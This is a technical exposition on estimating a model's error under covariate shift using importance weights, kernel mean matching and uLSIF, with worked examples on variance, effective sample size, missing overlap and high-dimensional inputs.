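For the source example $x_i$, let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss, $r_i=r(x_i)$ the expected loss, $w_i$ the true weight and $\hat w_i$ the fitted one. Let $w_i^\circ$ be the weight that the method would give with the same settings and unlimited data. With $R$ for the target error, the error of the plain estimate is

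$$
\hat R_{\text{plain}}-R=\underbrace{\frac1{n_s}\sum_i\hat w_i(\ell_i-r_i)}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1{n_s}\sum_i w_ir_i-R}_{\text{source inputs drawn}}+\underbrace{\frac1{n_s}\sum_i(\hat w_i-w_i^\circ)\,r_i}_{\text{error in fitted weights}}+\underbrace{\frac1{n_s}\sum_i(w_i^\circ-w_i)\,r_i}_{\text{bias from the settings}} .
$$

All the added terms cancel, so this is an identity. Yu and Szepesvári start their analysis of kernel mean matching from a similar split.

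| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Whether the model happened to err on the inputs drawn | More source examples, more even weights |
| Source inputs drawn | Too many or too few examples of some kind | More source examples |
| Error in fitted weights | Noise in both samples | More source and target inputs, a stronger penalty |
| Bias from the settings | Weight cap, ridge penalty, too wide a kernel | A looser cap, a smaller penalty, a better width |

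Unlabelled target inputs reduce only the error in the fitted weights. More data of either kind does nothing about the bias from the settings.

### The variance with known weights

Suppose for now that we know the true weights, so the last two parts are zero. The plain estimate is then an average of $n_s$ independent terms $w(x)\ell(x,y)$, each with mean $R$, and its variance is

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{plain}})=\frac1{n_s}\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)^2\ell(x,y)^2\big]-R^2\Big).
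$$

In the two-type example the loss is 0 or 1, so $\ell^2=\ell$. The expectation is 0.8 × 0.625² × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5² × 0.30 = 0.391. Subtracting 0.175² leaves 0.36, and with 100 examples the standard error is √(0.36/100) = 6.0 percentage points. Label noise alone would give 5.3 points and the draw of source inputs 2.9. (The squares add up, not the standard errors.)

The error of the self-normalised estimate is $\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-R)/\sum_i w_i$. In a large sample the denominator is close to $n_s$, so the variance is approximately

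$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{SN}})\approx\frac1{n_s}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)^2(\ell(x,y)-R)^2\big].
$$

This gives 5.5 points. With 100 labelled target examples, we could average the losses directly, and the standard error would be √(0.175 × 0.825/100) = 3.8 points.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) bounds the variance without using the details of the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}_s[w^2\ell^2]$ is at most the mean squared weight $\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]$, here 1.56. That is far above the true 0.391, because a model that seldom errs has zero loss on most examples. A limiting case of the paper's more general inequality is more useful for accurate models. It bounds $\mathbb{E}_s[w^2\ell^2]$ by the largest weight times the target error, here 2.5 × 0.175 = 0.44, so the standard error is below √(0.44/100) = 6.6 points.

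### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarises the cost of uneven weights in one number:

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n_s}{\mathbb{E}_s[w(x)^2]} .
$$

If 80 weights are 0.625 and 20 are 2.5, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 156.25, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ = 10,000/156.25 = 64. If all the weights were equal, it would be 100.

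The formula follows from the variance of the self-normalised estimate if the squared deviation $(\ell-R)^2$ is independent of the weight. The expectation then factors into $\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]$ times the variance of the loss, and the estimate is as precise as one from $n_{\text{eff}}$ labelled target examples. For 64 such examples, the standard error would be 4.7 points, but the actual one is 5.5.

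The formula overstates the effective sample size here because the model errs mostly where the weights are large. Type B contributes 80% of the mean squared weight (0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25 out of 1.5625), and the average squared deviation of the loss is 0.226 on type B against 0.063 on type A. The reweighted sample is as precise as 0.144/0.302 × 100 = 48 labelled target examples with the self-normalised estimate, and 40 with the plain one.

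If we swap the two error rates, so that the model errs on 30% of type A and 5% of type B, the target error is still 17.5%, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is still 64 because the weights haven't changed. But the standard error falls to 3.9 points with the self-normalised estimate and 3.5 with the plain one, which makes the sample equivalent to 97 and 115 target examples respectively. The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot give 115, because it never exceeds $n_s$.

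The usual formula for effective sample size approximates $n_s$ times the variance of an average over $n_s$ target draws, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) starts from this definition. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that the defined quantity depends on the function being averaged, so the same weighted samples can work well for one function and very badly for another. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) says that deriving the usual formula takes several approximations and strong assumptions, and that the result can be far from the defined quantity. The survey also lists a more cautious alternative, the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight, which is 40 in the example.

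The usual effective sample size formula is still a good first check because it doesn't require losses. If it gives 5 for a sample of 1,000, the estimate is very unlikely to be precise, but if it gives 640, the precision depends on where the model's errors are.

### A Gaussian example and the effect of dimension

With two types the largest weight was 2.5. To see how weights behave for continuous inputs, take the distributions from the first experiment of Huang and colleagues, a source that is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 and a target that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The density ratio is

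$$
w(x)=\frac{0.5}{0.3}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\cdot0.3^2}+\frac{(x-0.5)^2}{2\cdot0.5^2}\Big).
$$

The weight peaks at 3.64 when $x=-0.28$ and is 0.42 at the source mean. The 16% of source inputs above 1 have weights of about 0.01 or less, so they contribute almost nothing.

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives a closed form for the divergence between normal distributions from which the mean squared weight follows. In one dimension it is

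$$
\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{2\sigma_s^2-\sigma_t^2}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_s^2-\sigma_t^2}\Big),
$$

where $\mu_s,\mu_t$ are the means and $\sigma_s,\sigma_t$ the standard deviations. In the example the difference in width contributes a factor of 1.30 and the difference in means a factor of 1.84, so the mean squared weight is 2.39. About 42% of the labelled sample remains.

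If an input has several independent coordinates, its weight is the product of the coordinates' weights, and the mean squared weights multiply as well. With five coordinates that all shift like this one, none of them dramatically, the mean squared weight is 2.39⁵ ≈ 79. The effective sample size is then about 1.3% of the actual one, or about 13 for a thousand labelled examples, and the largest possible weight is about 640.

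The lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* describe the same effect. The standard deviation of a weighted estimate always falls as $1/\sqrt{n_s}$, whatever the number of dimensions, but the constant in front grows exponentially with it. If the source is 1.2 times as wide as the target in each of 100 coordinates and has the same mean, the formula above gives a mean squared weight of about 134. (The notes give about 18,000 for this case, which is the square of that figure.)

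The effective sample size depends on how many coordinates shift, since a coordinate with the same distribution in both samples contributes a factor of 1. The weights can also leave out shifted coordinates that don't affect the model's errors. If the expected loss depends on only one of the five coordinates, weights computed from that coordinate alone still give the right target error, and the effective sample size is 42% of the sample instead of 1.3%. Leaving out a shifted coordinate that does affect the errors causes bias.

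### When the variance is infinite

The formula for the mean squared weight contains $\sqrt{2\sigma_s^2-\sigma_t^2}$, so it has no real value when the target is more than √2 ≈ 1.41 times as wide as the source. Cortes and colleagues show that the variance of the weights is then infinite. The weights are already unbounded when the target is wider than the source, or equally wide with a different mean.

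Swapping source and target in the Gaussian example gives a source with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and a target with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which is 1.67 times as wide. The weight is 0.9 at one source standard deviation above the source mean, 4.3 at two and 39 at three. About 21% of the target lies more than three source standard deviations above the source mean, but 87% of source samples of size 100 contain no example there. The plain estimate leaves out that fifth of the target in those samples, and one or two examples dominate it in the rest.

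The plain estimate is still unbiased in this situation and still converges to the target error, but not at the rate $1/\sqrt{n_s}$. The problem is hard to detect from the sample because the computed $n_{\text{eff}}$ is always finite and is largest in samples that missed the tail.

Cortes and colleagues describe a target distribution with the same mean as the source but ten times as wide. A few extreme source examples then outweigh all the others. With 1,000 examples, the outermost one can easily weigh hundreds of times as much as one at the centre. They also simulated training a classifier with the true weights. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the classifier's error was still near 50% after 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times, where the weights are unbounded but their variance is finite, the error fell quickly.

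For weights that are unbounded but have finite variance, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every model in a class at once and shrinks as $n_s^{-3/8}$. For one fixed model, Chebyshev's inequality gives the usual $n_s^{-1/2}$ rate.

### Fitted weights and the size of the target sample

With fitted weights, the size of the target sample matters too. In the two-type example with the type kernel, kernel mean matching gives each type its share of the target sample. The estimate is therefore the target sample's share of each type times the model's observed error rate on it, summed over the types. For a source sample that splits exactly 80 to 20, the variance has two parts:

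$$
\underbrace{\frac{0.5^2\times0.0475}{0.8\,n_s}+\frac{0.5^2\times0.21}{0.2\,n_s}}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{(0.30-0.05)^2\times0.25}{n_t}}_{\text{target sample}} .
$$

The numbers 0.0475 and 0.21 are the variances of the loss within each type.

| Weights | Source examples | Target inputs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain estimate | 100 | not used | 6.0 |
| True, self-normalised | 100 | not used | 5.5 |
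| Fitted | 100 | 100 | 5.4 |
| Fitted | 100 | unlimited | 5.3 |
| Fitted | 200 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Fitted | 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Fitted | 1,000 | unlimited | 1.7 |

With 100 labelled examples, adding 100 more lowers the standard error by 1.5 points, while an unlimited supply of target inputs lowers it by only 0.1. The size of the target sample starts to matter once labelled examples are plentiful.

As before, fitted weights also correct for an unlucky mix in the source sample. This removes the part of the error that comes from which source inputs were drawn, so fitted weights do slightly better than the true weights. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with the two normal distributions above. They fitted a straight line to a cubic curve from 100 source points, and over 100 trials KMM weights gave a lower loss on the target than the true ratio. However, their experiment tested training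 rather than error estimation, and two types are the most favourable case for fitting. With many inputs and a flexible kernel, fitted weights also contain noise of their own.

Huang and colleagues bound how well any weights can be expected to match the two kernel means. Suppose we used the true weights. The weighted source's kernel mean would still differ from the target sample's, because both come from finite samples. For a kernel with $k(x,x)\le1$, such as the Gaussian, and true weights of at most $B$, the distance is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

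$$
\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n_s}+\frac1{n_t}} .
$$

Each target feature vector has length at most 1, so averaging $n_t$ of them leaves a squared error of order $1/n_t$. Weighting can increase a source vector's length to $B$, so averaging $n_s$ weighted source vectors leaves a squared error of order $B^2/n_s$. In the two-type example with $B=2.5$ and 100 source and 100 target inputs, the second square root is 0.27. Using 400 source inputs lowers it to 0.16, but unlimited target inputs lower it only to 0.25, because they can't bring it below $B/\sqrt{n_s}$.

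KMM chooses the weights that minimize the distance, so if its constraints allow the true weights, the fitted weights have a distance no larger than that of the true weights. Huang and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee the fitted weights are close to the true ones.

The term $B^2$ is a worst case. On average the squared distance is at most $\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]/n_s+1/n_t$, which is about $1/n_{\text{eff}}+1/n_t$. For the five shifted coordinates, $B^2$ is about 409,000 and the mean squared weight is 79, so using $B^2$ overstates the source term by a factor of about 5,000. As a rule of thumb, target inputs far in excess of the effective sample size add little, because $1/n_t$ is then already small compared with $1/n_{\text{eff}}$.

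### Convergence rates for kernel mean matching

A small distance between kernel means makes for an accurate error estimate only if the expected loss $r$ suits the kernel. Yu and Szepesvári prove that if $r$ belongs to the RKHS, the true ratio is at most $B$, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$
|\hat R_{\text{plain}}-R|\le\big(1+2C\lVert r\rVert\big)\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{B^2}{n_s}+\frac1{n_t}\Big)\log\frac6\delta}\;,
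$$

where $C^2$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$ and $\lVert r\rVert$ is the length of $r$ in the RKHS. The proof bounds label noise and the draw of source inputs separately, each by a term of order $B/\sqrt{n_s}$. For the error in the weights, the reproducing property turns $\frac1{n_s}\sum_i(\hat w_i-w_i)r_i$ into the inner product of $r$ with the difference between two weighted kernel means. Both of those are close to the target's kernel mean, so they are close to each other, and the inner product is at most $\lVert r\rVert$ times their distance.

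The bound shows how the error scales, but it is much too loose to report. In the two-type example, with $B=2.5$, 100 inputs of each kind and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 134 percentage points, while the standard error is 5.4. Reducing the bound to 5 points would take about 72,000 inputs of each kind. Adil and Błasiok restate the requirement for an error of $\epsilon$ as roughly $(MB/\epsilon)^2$ source and $(M/\epsilon)^2$ target examples, where $M$ bounds $\lVert r\rVert$, so the source needs $B^2$ times as many examples as the target.

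If $r$ is outside the RKHS, the rate depends on how well functions in the RKHS approximate it. Suppose functions of length at most $G$ come within an average distance of order $G^{-\theta/2}$ of $r$, so a larger $\theta$ means $r$ is easier to approximate. The error bound then shrinks as $n^{-\theta/(2(\theta+2))}$ in both sample sizes. This approaches the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate as $\theta$ grows. With $\theta=2$ the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. KMM achieves these rates even when $\theta$ is unknown.

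With a Gaussian kernel, such an approximation is generally possible only if $r$ is infinitely differentiable. For less smooth functions, Yu and Szepesvári prove a bound of order $\log^{-s}\!\big(\tfrac{n_sn_t}{n_s+n_t}\big)$, where $s$ measures smoothness. With $s=1$, increasing both samples from 1,000 to a million inputs only about halves the bound.

The guarantee can be even weaker for a classifier's error rate. If 70% of the labels along a stretch of the decision boundary are positive, the model errs on 30% of nearby inputs where it predicts positive and on 70% where it predicts negative, so $r$ jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at the boundary. No continuous function can approximate a jump closely everywhere, so even the logarithmic bound does not apply. The argument behind the bounds still shows that the estimate converges when the kernel is universal, but not how fast. A loss without jumps, such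 as the squared error of a smooth regression model on smoothly varying data, does not have this problem.

Yu and Szepesvári also compare KMM with a plug-in estimate, which fits a predictor of the loss on the source and averages its predictions over the target inputs. Their bound for the plug-in estimate shrinks no faster than $n_s^{-1/4}$, so they conclude that KMM is superior. However, Adil and Błasiok show that when $r$ belongs to the RKHS, a plug-in estimate fitted instead by regression on absolute errors needs about as many samples as KMM. KMM's apparent advantage therefore came from the particular plug-in method and bound that Yu and Szepesvári used. The standard analysis is too coarse to explain any advantage KMM has in practice.

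These bounds assume independent examples. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) obtains the usual rate for dependent sequences too, if the source sample is large enough. The more slowly the dependence fades, the larger the sample must be.

### Convergence rates for uLSIF and related estimators

The results for least-squares fitting concern the weights, and the bias bound from the section on uLSIF carries them over to the error estimate.

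For uLSIF with a fixed set of bumps, Kanamori and colleagues show that the expected objective exceeds the best value attainable with those bumps and that penalty by a constant divided by $2n_s$. The objective is half the mean squared error of the weights plus a constant, so the mean squared error approaches its minimum at the rate $1/n_s$. This minimum is generally above zero, even with unlimited data, because 100 bumps cannot represent every ratio and the penalty shrinks their coefficients. The theorem also assumes that $n_t$ grows faster than $n_s^2$, which makes the noise from the target sample negligible. For 1,000 labelled examples, that suggests well over a million target inputs.

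KuLSIF, the kernelised version, does not use a fixed set of basis functions, so the error floor can vanish. Kanamori and colleagues prove that if the true ratio belongs to the RKHS, the root mean square error of the weights is of order $\sqrt\lambda$, provided $\lambda$ goes to zero more slowly than about one over the smaller of the two sample sizes. With a Gaussian kernel on a bounded set of inputs, the rate can come close to $1/\sqrt{\min(n_s,n_t)}$, so here too extra target inputs cannot make up for a small source sample.

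The KuLSIF theorem places a condition on the ratio, whereas the KMM theorem places one on the loss. This is an advantage when estimating a classifier's error rate, because the loss has jumps. The KuLSIF condition requires a bounded ratio. It can hold for normal distributions with different means or variances when the target is the narrower one, although Kanamori and colleagues say that it excludes such pairs. In the Gaussian example, the ratio never exceeds 3.64 and belongs to the RKHS of any Gaussian kernel with a width below about 0.53.

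Adil and Błasiok allow any bounded loss and put conditions on the distributions instead. For two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions that are close to each other, on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ examples from each are enough, or $d/\epsilon^2$ if the spread is the same in every direction. If logistic regression estimates the ratio and both distributions belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes the normal, gamma and Poisson distributions) with $D$ parameters, the sufficient number grows as $B^4D/\epsilon^8$, where $B$ now measures how far apart the distributions are. Halving the error then takes 256 times as many examples. Fewer examples may be enough in each case, but these numbers indicate how many it can take when the loss is assumed only to be bounded.

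Simpler estimators also converge more slowly as the dimension grows. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) obtains a mean squared error of order $1/n_s+1/n_t$ for a matching estimator only if the number of features is at most twice a smoothness index of the function being averaged. The index is at most 1, so this rate requires at most two features.

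Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, allow the ratio to be unbounded. They first estimate the relative ratio from the previous section, which is always bounded, then truncate the estimate and convert it back to an ordinary ratio of at most $D$, a threshold that grows with the sample. If the ratio has a finite $m$-th moment, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_s[w^m]$ is finite, the error of the weights shrinks as

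$$
n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)},
$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs from each distribution and $\iota\ge\frac12$ measures how smooth the relative ratio is. The bound therefore shrinks only if more than four moments are finite. To give a sense of scale, the fourth moment for two normal distributions is finite only if the target is less than 15% wider than the source. The variance of the estimate with known weights needs only the second moment, which allows a target 41% wider. Estimating an unbounded ratio is thus harder than using one.

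To train a regression model with $n$ labelled examples, Liu and colleagues need up to $n^2$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, including the source. uLSIF can also use unlabelled source inputs, because its matrix $\hat H$ averages over source inputs without using their labels.

### Trading variance for bias

A weight cap or a ridge penalty makes the weights more even, which lowers the variance and keeps it finite but adds bias. The next table gives the bias and variance of the self-normalised estimate in the two-type example, with each row's weights held fixed from sample to sample. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

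| Weights | Effective sample size ($n_s=100$) | Bias (points) | Standard error ($n_s=100$) | Typical error ($n_s=100$) | Typical error ($n_s=1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 64 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Capped at 2 | 73 | −1.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Ridge penalty $\lambda=0.1$ | 75 | −1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Square roots of the true weights | 90 | −4.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| All equal to 1 | 100 | −7.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 |

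The cap and the penalty help slightly with 100 labelled examples but hurt with 1,000, because the variance is then ten times smaller and the bias is unchanged. With fewer than about 38 examples, even the unweighted source error would typically be closer to the target error than the estimate that uses the true weights.

The cap should therefore rise and the penalty fall as the labelled sample grows. The theorems above likewise require $\lambda$ to go to zero in KuLSIF and the threshold $D$ of Liu and colleagues to grow as a power of the sample size. A cap of 30 or a penalty of 0.1 carried over from a smaller study may be too strict for a larger one.

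The effective sample size rises down the table as the bias gets worse. A high value can mean that the two distributions overlap well, or that the settings have flattened the weights. Laghuvarapu and colleagues show the opposite pattern in a simulation where part of the target has little source data. Weights from a classifier were heavy-tailed and reduced the effective sample size, while KMM brought the averages of the two samples closer together. Interpreting the effective sample size therefore also requires the comparison of averages from the previous section.

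Cortes and colleagues tried evening out known weights in training by replacing each weight with the average over its quantile. Many quantiles reproduce the true weights, and a single quantile makes all the weights equal. With the number of quantiles chosen by cross-validation, this method converged faster than using the true weights. They also tried capping the weights, which made no difference until the cap affected the largest 1% of weights, and then made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they are estimation errors. With KMM or uLSIF, some of the large weights are likely to be estimation errors, so capping could help more than it did in their experiment.

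A third way to reduce the variance is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, as Shimodaira proposed. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, note that the best power depends on the size of the shift, the tail of the ratio, the noise and the accuracy of the estimated weights, and they average models trained with several powers. For estimating a fixed model's error, the square roots in the table do worse than the cap or the penalty at both sample sizes. They lower type B's weight by more than a third and raise type A's by a quarter, which moves the estimate more than halfway back to the source error.

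## Where reweighting cannot recover the target error

Raising the weight cap in kernel mean matching or lowering the penalty in uLSIF reduces bias, and more data offsets the extra variance. This works only if the labelled data hold information about everything the model meets in deployment. It fails when part of the target never occurs in the source or when the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. With many input features, the labelled data may hold enough information, but the weight estimates improve very slowly as data are added.

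### Inputs that never occur in the source

Suppose the target is 45% type A, 45% type B and 10% type C, which never occurs in the source. If the model's error rate is 5% on type A and 30% on type B, these two types contribute 0.45 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 15.75% to the target error. Type C contributes nothing if the model is always right on it and 10 percentage points if it is always wrong. The target error can therefore be anything from 15.75% to 25.75%.

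More source labels and target inputs make the 15.75% and the 10% share more precise, respectively, but the range stays ten points wide. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which studies how to certify the error rate of a model that may decline to answer, proves a general version of this. The model might never err on the missing inputs, or it might often err on them. The source labels and the unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure, even a randomised one, behaves the same way in both. In the example, the model could be right on all of the missing inputs or wrong on all of them, and any number a method reports is at least 5 points off in one of those two cases.

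*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the target error can still be bounded without overlap, but a consistent estimate needs further assumptions. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), which uses data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how well another would do, assumes smoothness. It splits the quantity being estimated into a part from the overlap, which the data determine, and a part from outside it, which smoothness bounds. If we assumed that the error rate on type C is within 10 points of the rate on type B, the range would shrink to between 17.75% and 19.75%, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

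A range that needs no smoothness can still be useful. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives ranges for the average effect of a treatment that require bounded outcomes but not overlap, and finds that they can be narrower than ordinary confidence intervals when overlap is poor. The same can happen when estimating a model's error. Suppose type C makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, so its true weight is 100. Among 1,000 labelled examples we expect one of type C, and 37% of samples contain none. A single error on type C moves the plain weighted estimate by 10 points. If the model errs on half of type C, this alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 7 points, while the range that ignores the type C labels extends only 5 points either side of its middle.

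*ODD* (2025) bounds a classifier's target error by its source error plus a term for the discrepancy between the two domains. To do so, it estimates the region where the domains overlap.

The cheapest remedy is to label 20 type C inputs from deployment, which would replace the ten-point range with an estimate whose standard error is at most 1.1 points.

### What the two methods return

Kernel mean matching and uLSIF both give a plausible error estimate in the following example. As before, the source has 80 type-A examples with 4 errors and 20 type-B examples with 6 errors. The 100 target inputs are now 45 of type A, 45 of type B and 10 of type C. The kernel is 1 within a type and 0 between types, and the weight cap is high enough to have no effect.

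| Method | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Average weight | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMM, $\varepsilon=0$ | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| KMM, $\varepsilon\ge0.1$ | 0.563 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 15.75% | 17.5% |
| uLSIF, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.556 | 2.14 | 0.87 | 15.1% | 17.3% |

With a sum tolerance of zero, KMM has to split type C's tenth between A and B, and it returns exactly the weights it gave without type C. A looser tolerance leaves that tenth out, as the cap of 2 did earlier. The plain estimate then falls to the bottom of the range, while the self-normalised estimate stays at 17.5%.

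With a Gaussian kernel, type C's weight would go to the nearest source examples. If type C's similarity to type B were 0.6, KMM would raise type B's weight to 2.55 and the plain estimate to 17.6%. That is a reasonable guess if type C is a variant of type B, but a bad one if the model fails on type C for a new reason.

The effective sample size does not show that the source lacks type C. It is 64 for both sets of KMM weights, the same as without type C, because it depends only on how uneven the source weights are. The average weight of 0.90 does indicate a gap, but the average can fall below 1 only if the tolerance allows it. KMM also cannot reduce its objective, the squared distance between the kernel means, to zero, because no weights can reproduce type C. However, the distance falls from 0.195 before weighting to 0.010 after it, which looks like success, and with 100 inputs on each side,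 chance alone can leave a distance that large.

uLSIF gives a clearer signal because its fitted function can be evaluated at target inputs. No source example holds down the bump on type C, so only the penalty limits its height, which is $0.1/\lambda$. For $\lambda=0.01$ the fitted ratio is 10 at type C inputs, against at most 2.14 at any source example. For $\lambda=0.001$ it is 100. The leave-one-out score is affected too. Type C alone contributes about −0.9 to it at $\lambda=0.01$ and −9 at $\lambda=0.001$, so cross-validation favours the smallest penalty on the grid. A very low score with a penalty at the edge of the grid is therefore a reason to look for missing overlap.

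A more direct check, which works for both methods, is to compute each target input's similarity to its nearest source example and list the inputs for which this is close to zero. These are also the inputs most worth labelling.

### Restricting the claim to the overlap

Instead of estimating the error on the whole target, one can drop the part without source examples and estimate the error on the rest. Selective kernel mean matching, introduced by Laghuvarapu and colleagues for conformal prediction, decides what to drop while it fits the weights. Each target input gets a selection variable $s_j$ between 0 (dropped) and 1 (kept), and the program becomes

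$$
\min_{\beta,\,s}\ \Big\lVert \frac1{n_s}\sum_i\beta_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac1{n_t}\sum_j s_j\,\varphi(x'_j)\Big\rVert^2
$$

subject to $0\le\beta_i\le B$, $0\le s_j\le1$, an average $s_j$ of at least $\tau$, and an average weight within $\varepsilon$ of the average $s_j$.

The derivative with respect to $s_j$ is proportional to the smoothed count of kept target inputs around $x'_j$ minus the smoothed count of reweighted source inputs there. The program drops a target input if this excess is above a threshold shared by all target inputs, which happens where target inputs are dense and the capped source weights are too small to match them. Most $s_j$ tend to end up near 0 or 1. A second stage discards target inputs with $s_j$ below 0.2 and runs ordinary KMM on the rest.

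In the example, setting $s_j$ to 0 for type C and 1 for the other types brings the mismatch to zero. The second stage then estimates an error of 17.5% on the 90% of the target that the source covers. Multiplying this estimate by 0.9 and adding 0 to 10 points for type C recovers the range from 15.75% to 25.75%.

The minimum share $\tau$ matters because the objective does not reward keeping more than that share. With $\tau=0.5$, the program could also reach zero by keeping all of type A, setting $s_j$ to 0.11 for type B and dropping type C. The second stage would then discard type B as well, and the estimate would be 5%. With $\tau=0.9$, only the sensible solution remains. Laghuvarapu and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. It is worth comparing the kept inputs with the dropped ones before trusting the estimate.

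The experiment used the five molecule datasets mentioned earlier. The test set was the 15% of molecules furthest from the average molecule in a standard binary encoding of their structure, and the weights used 64 features from the model's last hidden layer. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between promised and actual coverage, for promised levels from 50% to 90%.

| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | KMM | Selective KMM | Test molecules kept |
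|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (blood–brain barrier) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 | 60% |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 77% |
| HIV (virus inhibition) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 62% |

KMM did better than no weights on all five datasets and better than classifier weights on four. The further gain from selection is harder to judge because the selective method predicts only for the molecules it keeps, which are presumably easier. On BBB-Martins, the selective method still missed the intended coverage by 21 points on average, and at the 90% level it covered 68.5%, less than the 71.9% of ordinary KMM. Keeping only target inputs that a kernel rates as similar to the source evidently does not ensure that the weights work for those inputs.

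The guarantee is asymptotic, covers only the kept inputs, and concerns coverage, not a model's average error. The experiments are still informative about error estimates. The weights are used to set the share of missed labels to a chosen level, so a gap in coverage is nearly the same as an error in a reweighted estimate of a 0/1 loss.

### Many input dimensions

Even with perfect overlap, weights that use many features can be useless, because the variance of the true weights grows quickly with the number of shifted features, as the previous section showed. Kernel methods have the further problem that, with many features, different pairs of points have nearly the same similarity.

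The squared distance between two inputs adds up their differences on every feature, and with many independent features the chance variation largely averages out. Most pairs in the earlier 64-feature example already had similar values. With 1,000 features of variance 1 and the kernel width at the median distance, two thirds of all pairs have a similarity between 0.59 and 0.62. A narrower kernel lowers all the similarities together instead of separating near neighbours from distant inputs. Shifting one of the 1,000 features by one standard deviation raises the average squared distance between a source and a target input from 2,000 to 2,001, while the squared distances of individual pairs vary by about 89. Averaging over many pairs will reveal the shift, but it takes far more data than testing that feature alone.

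A feature unrelated to the model's errors can do more harm than noise. *Improved Transferability of Data‐Driven Damage Models Through Sample Selection Bias Correction*, a study of flood damage, describes KMM's equal treatment of all input variables as a weakness. In the two-type example, with the target again split 50 to 50, suppose each record also contains the version of the app that sent it. The old version sent 95% of the source records, and the new version sent 95% of the target records. Version is independent of type and does not affect the model's errors, but the correct weight for a new-version record is still 0.95/0.05 = 19 times its type weight.

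| Features used for the weights | Effective sample size (of 100) | Approximate standard error (points) | Value the estimate converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 64 | 5.5 | 17.5% |
| Type and version | 3.5 | 23 | 17.5% |
| Version | 5.5 | 13 | 10% |
| None | 100 | 3.0 | 10% |

Weighting on both features is correct in principle but does not work with 100 examples. About 37% of source samples of that size contain no type-B records from the new version, although these records make up 47.5% of the target. If the whole source came from the old version and the whole target from the new one, the two would not overlap, even though the source labels would be enough to calculate the 17.5% error.

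### Weighting on fewer features

As with the five shifted coordinates in the previous section, leaving out features can make the estimate usable. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, project the inputs onto fewer than four dimensions, often one, before running uLSIF. They prove that a projection never raises the mean squared weight. The full weight is the weight of the kept part times the weight of the dropped part given the kept part. The second factor averages 1, so its mean square is at least 1, and dropping it cannot increase the variance. In the table, dropping the version feature lowers the mean squared weight from 28.2 to 1.56.

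Dropping features can bias the estimate, because the dropped features stay distributed as in the source. It causes no bias if, among inputs with the same kept features, either the expected loss does not depend on the dropped features or the dropped features have the same distribution in source and target. Dropping version meets the first condition. Dropping type meets neither, and weighting on version alone returns the estimate to the source error of 10%, with a larger standard error than using no weights. Wang and Rudin bound the bias by a product of two factors, one measuring how much the dropped features shift and the other how poorly the kept features predict the loss.

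Wang and Rudin's method searches for the projection by minimising the weighted loss of a linear model trained on it, plus a penalty on the squared weights. They simulated data with 12 features, of which two affected the label and the other ten shifted strongly. With 200 labelled examples, the method had an average target loss of 0.14, while uLSIF on all 12 features and unweighted training both had 0.25. When they made the two useful features depend on each other in the source but not in the target, the search could no longer identify which feature mattered in the target, and the loss rose to 0.22. Reducing the dimension helped on some real datasets but not on others.

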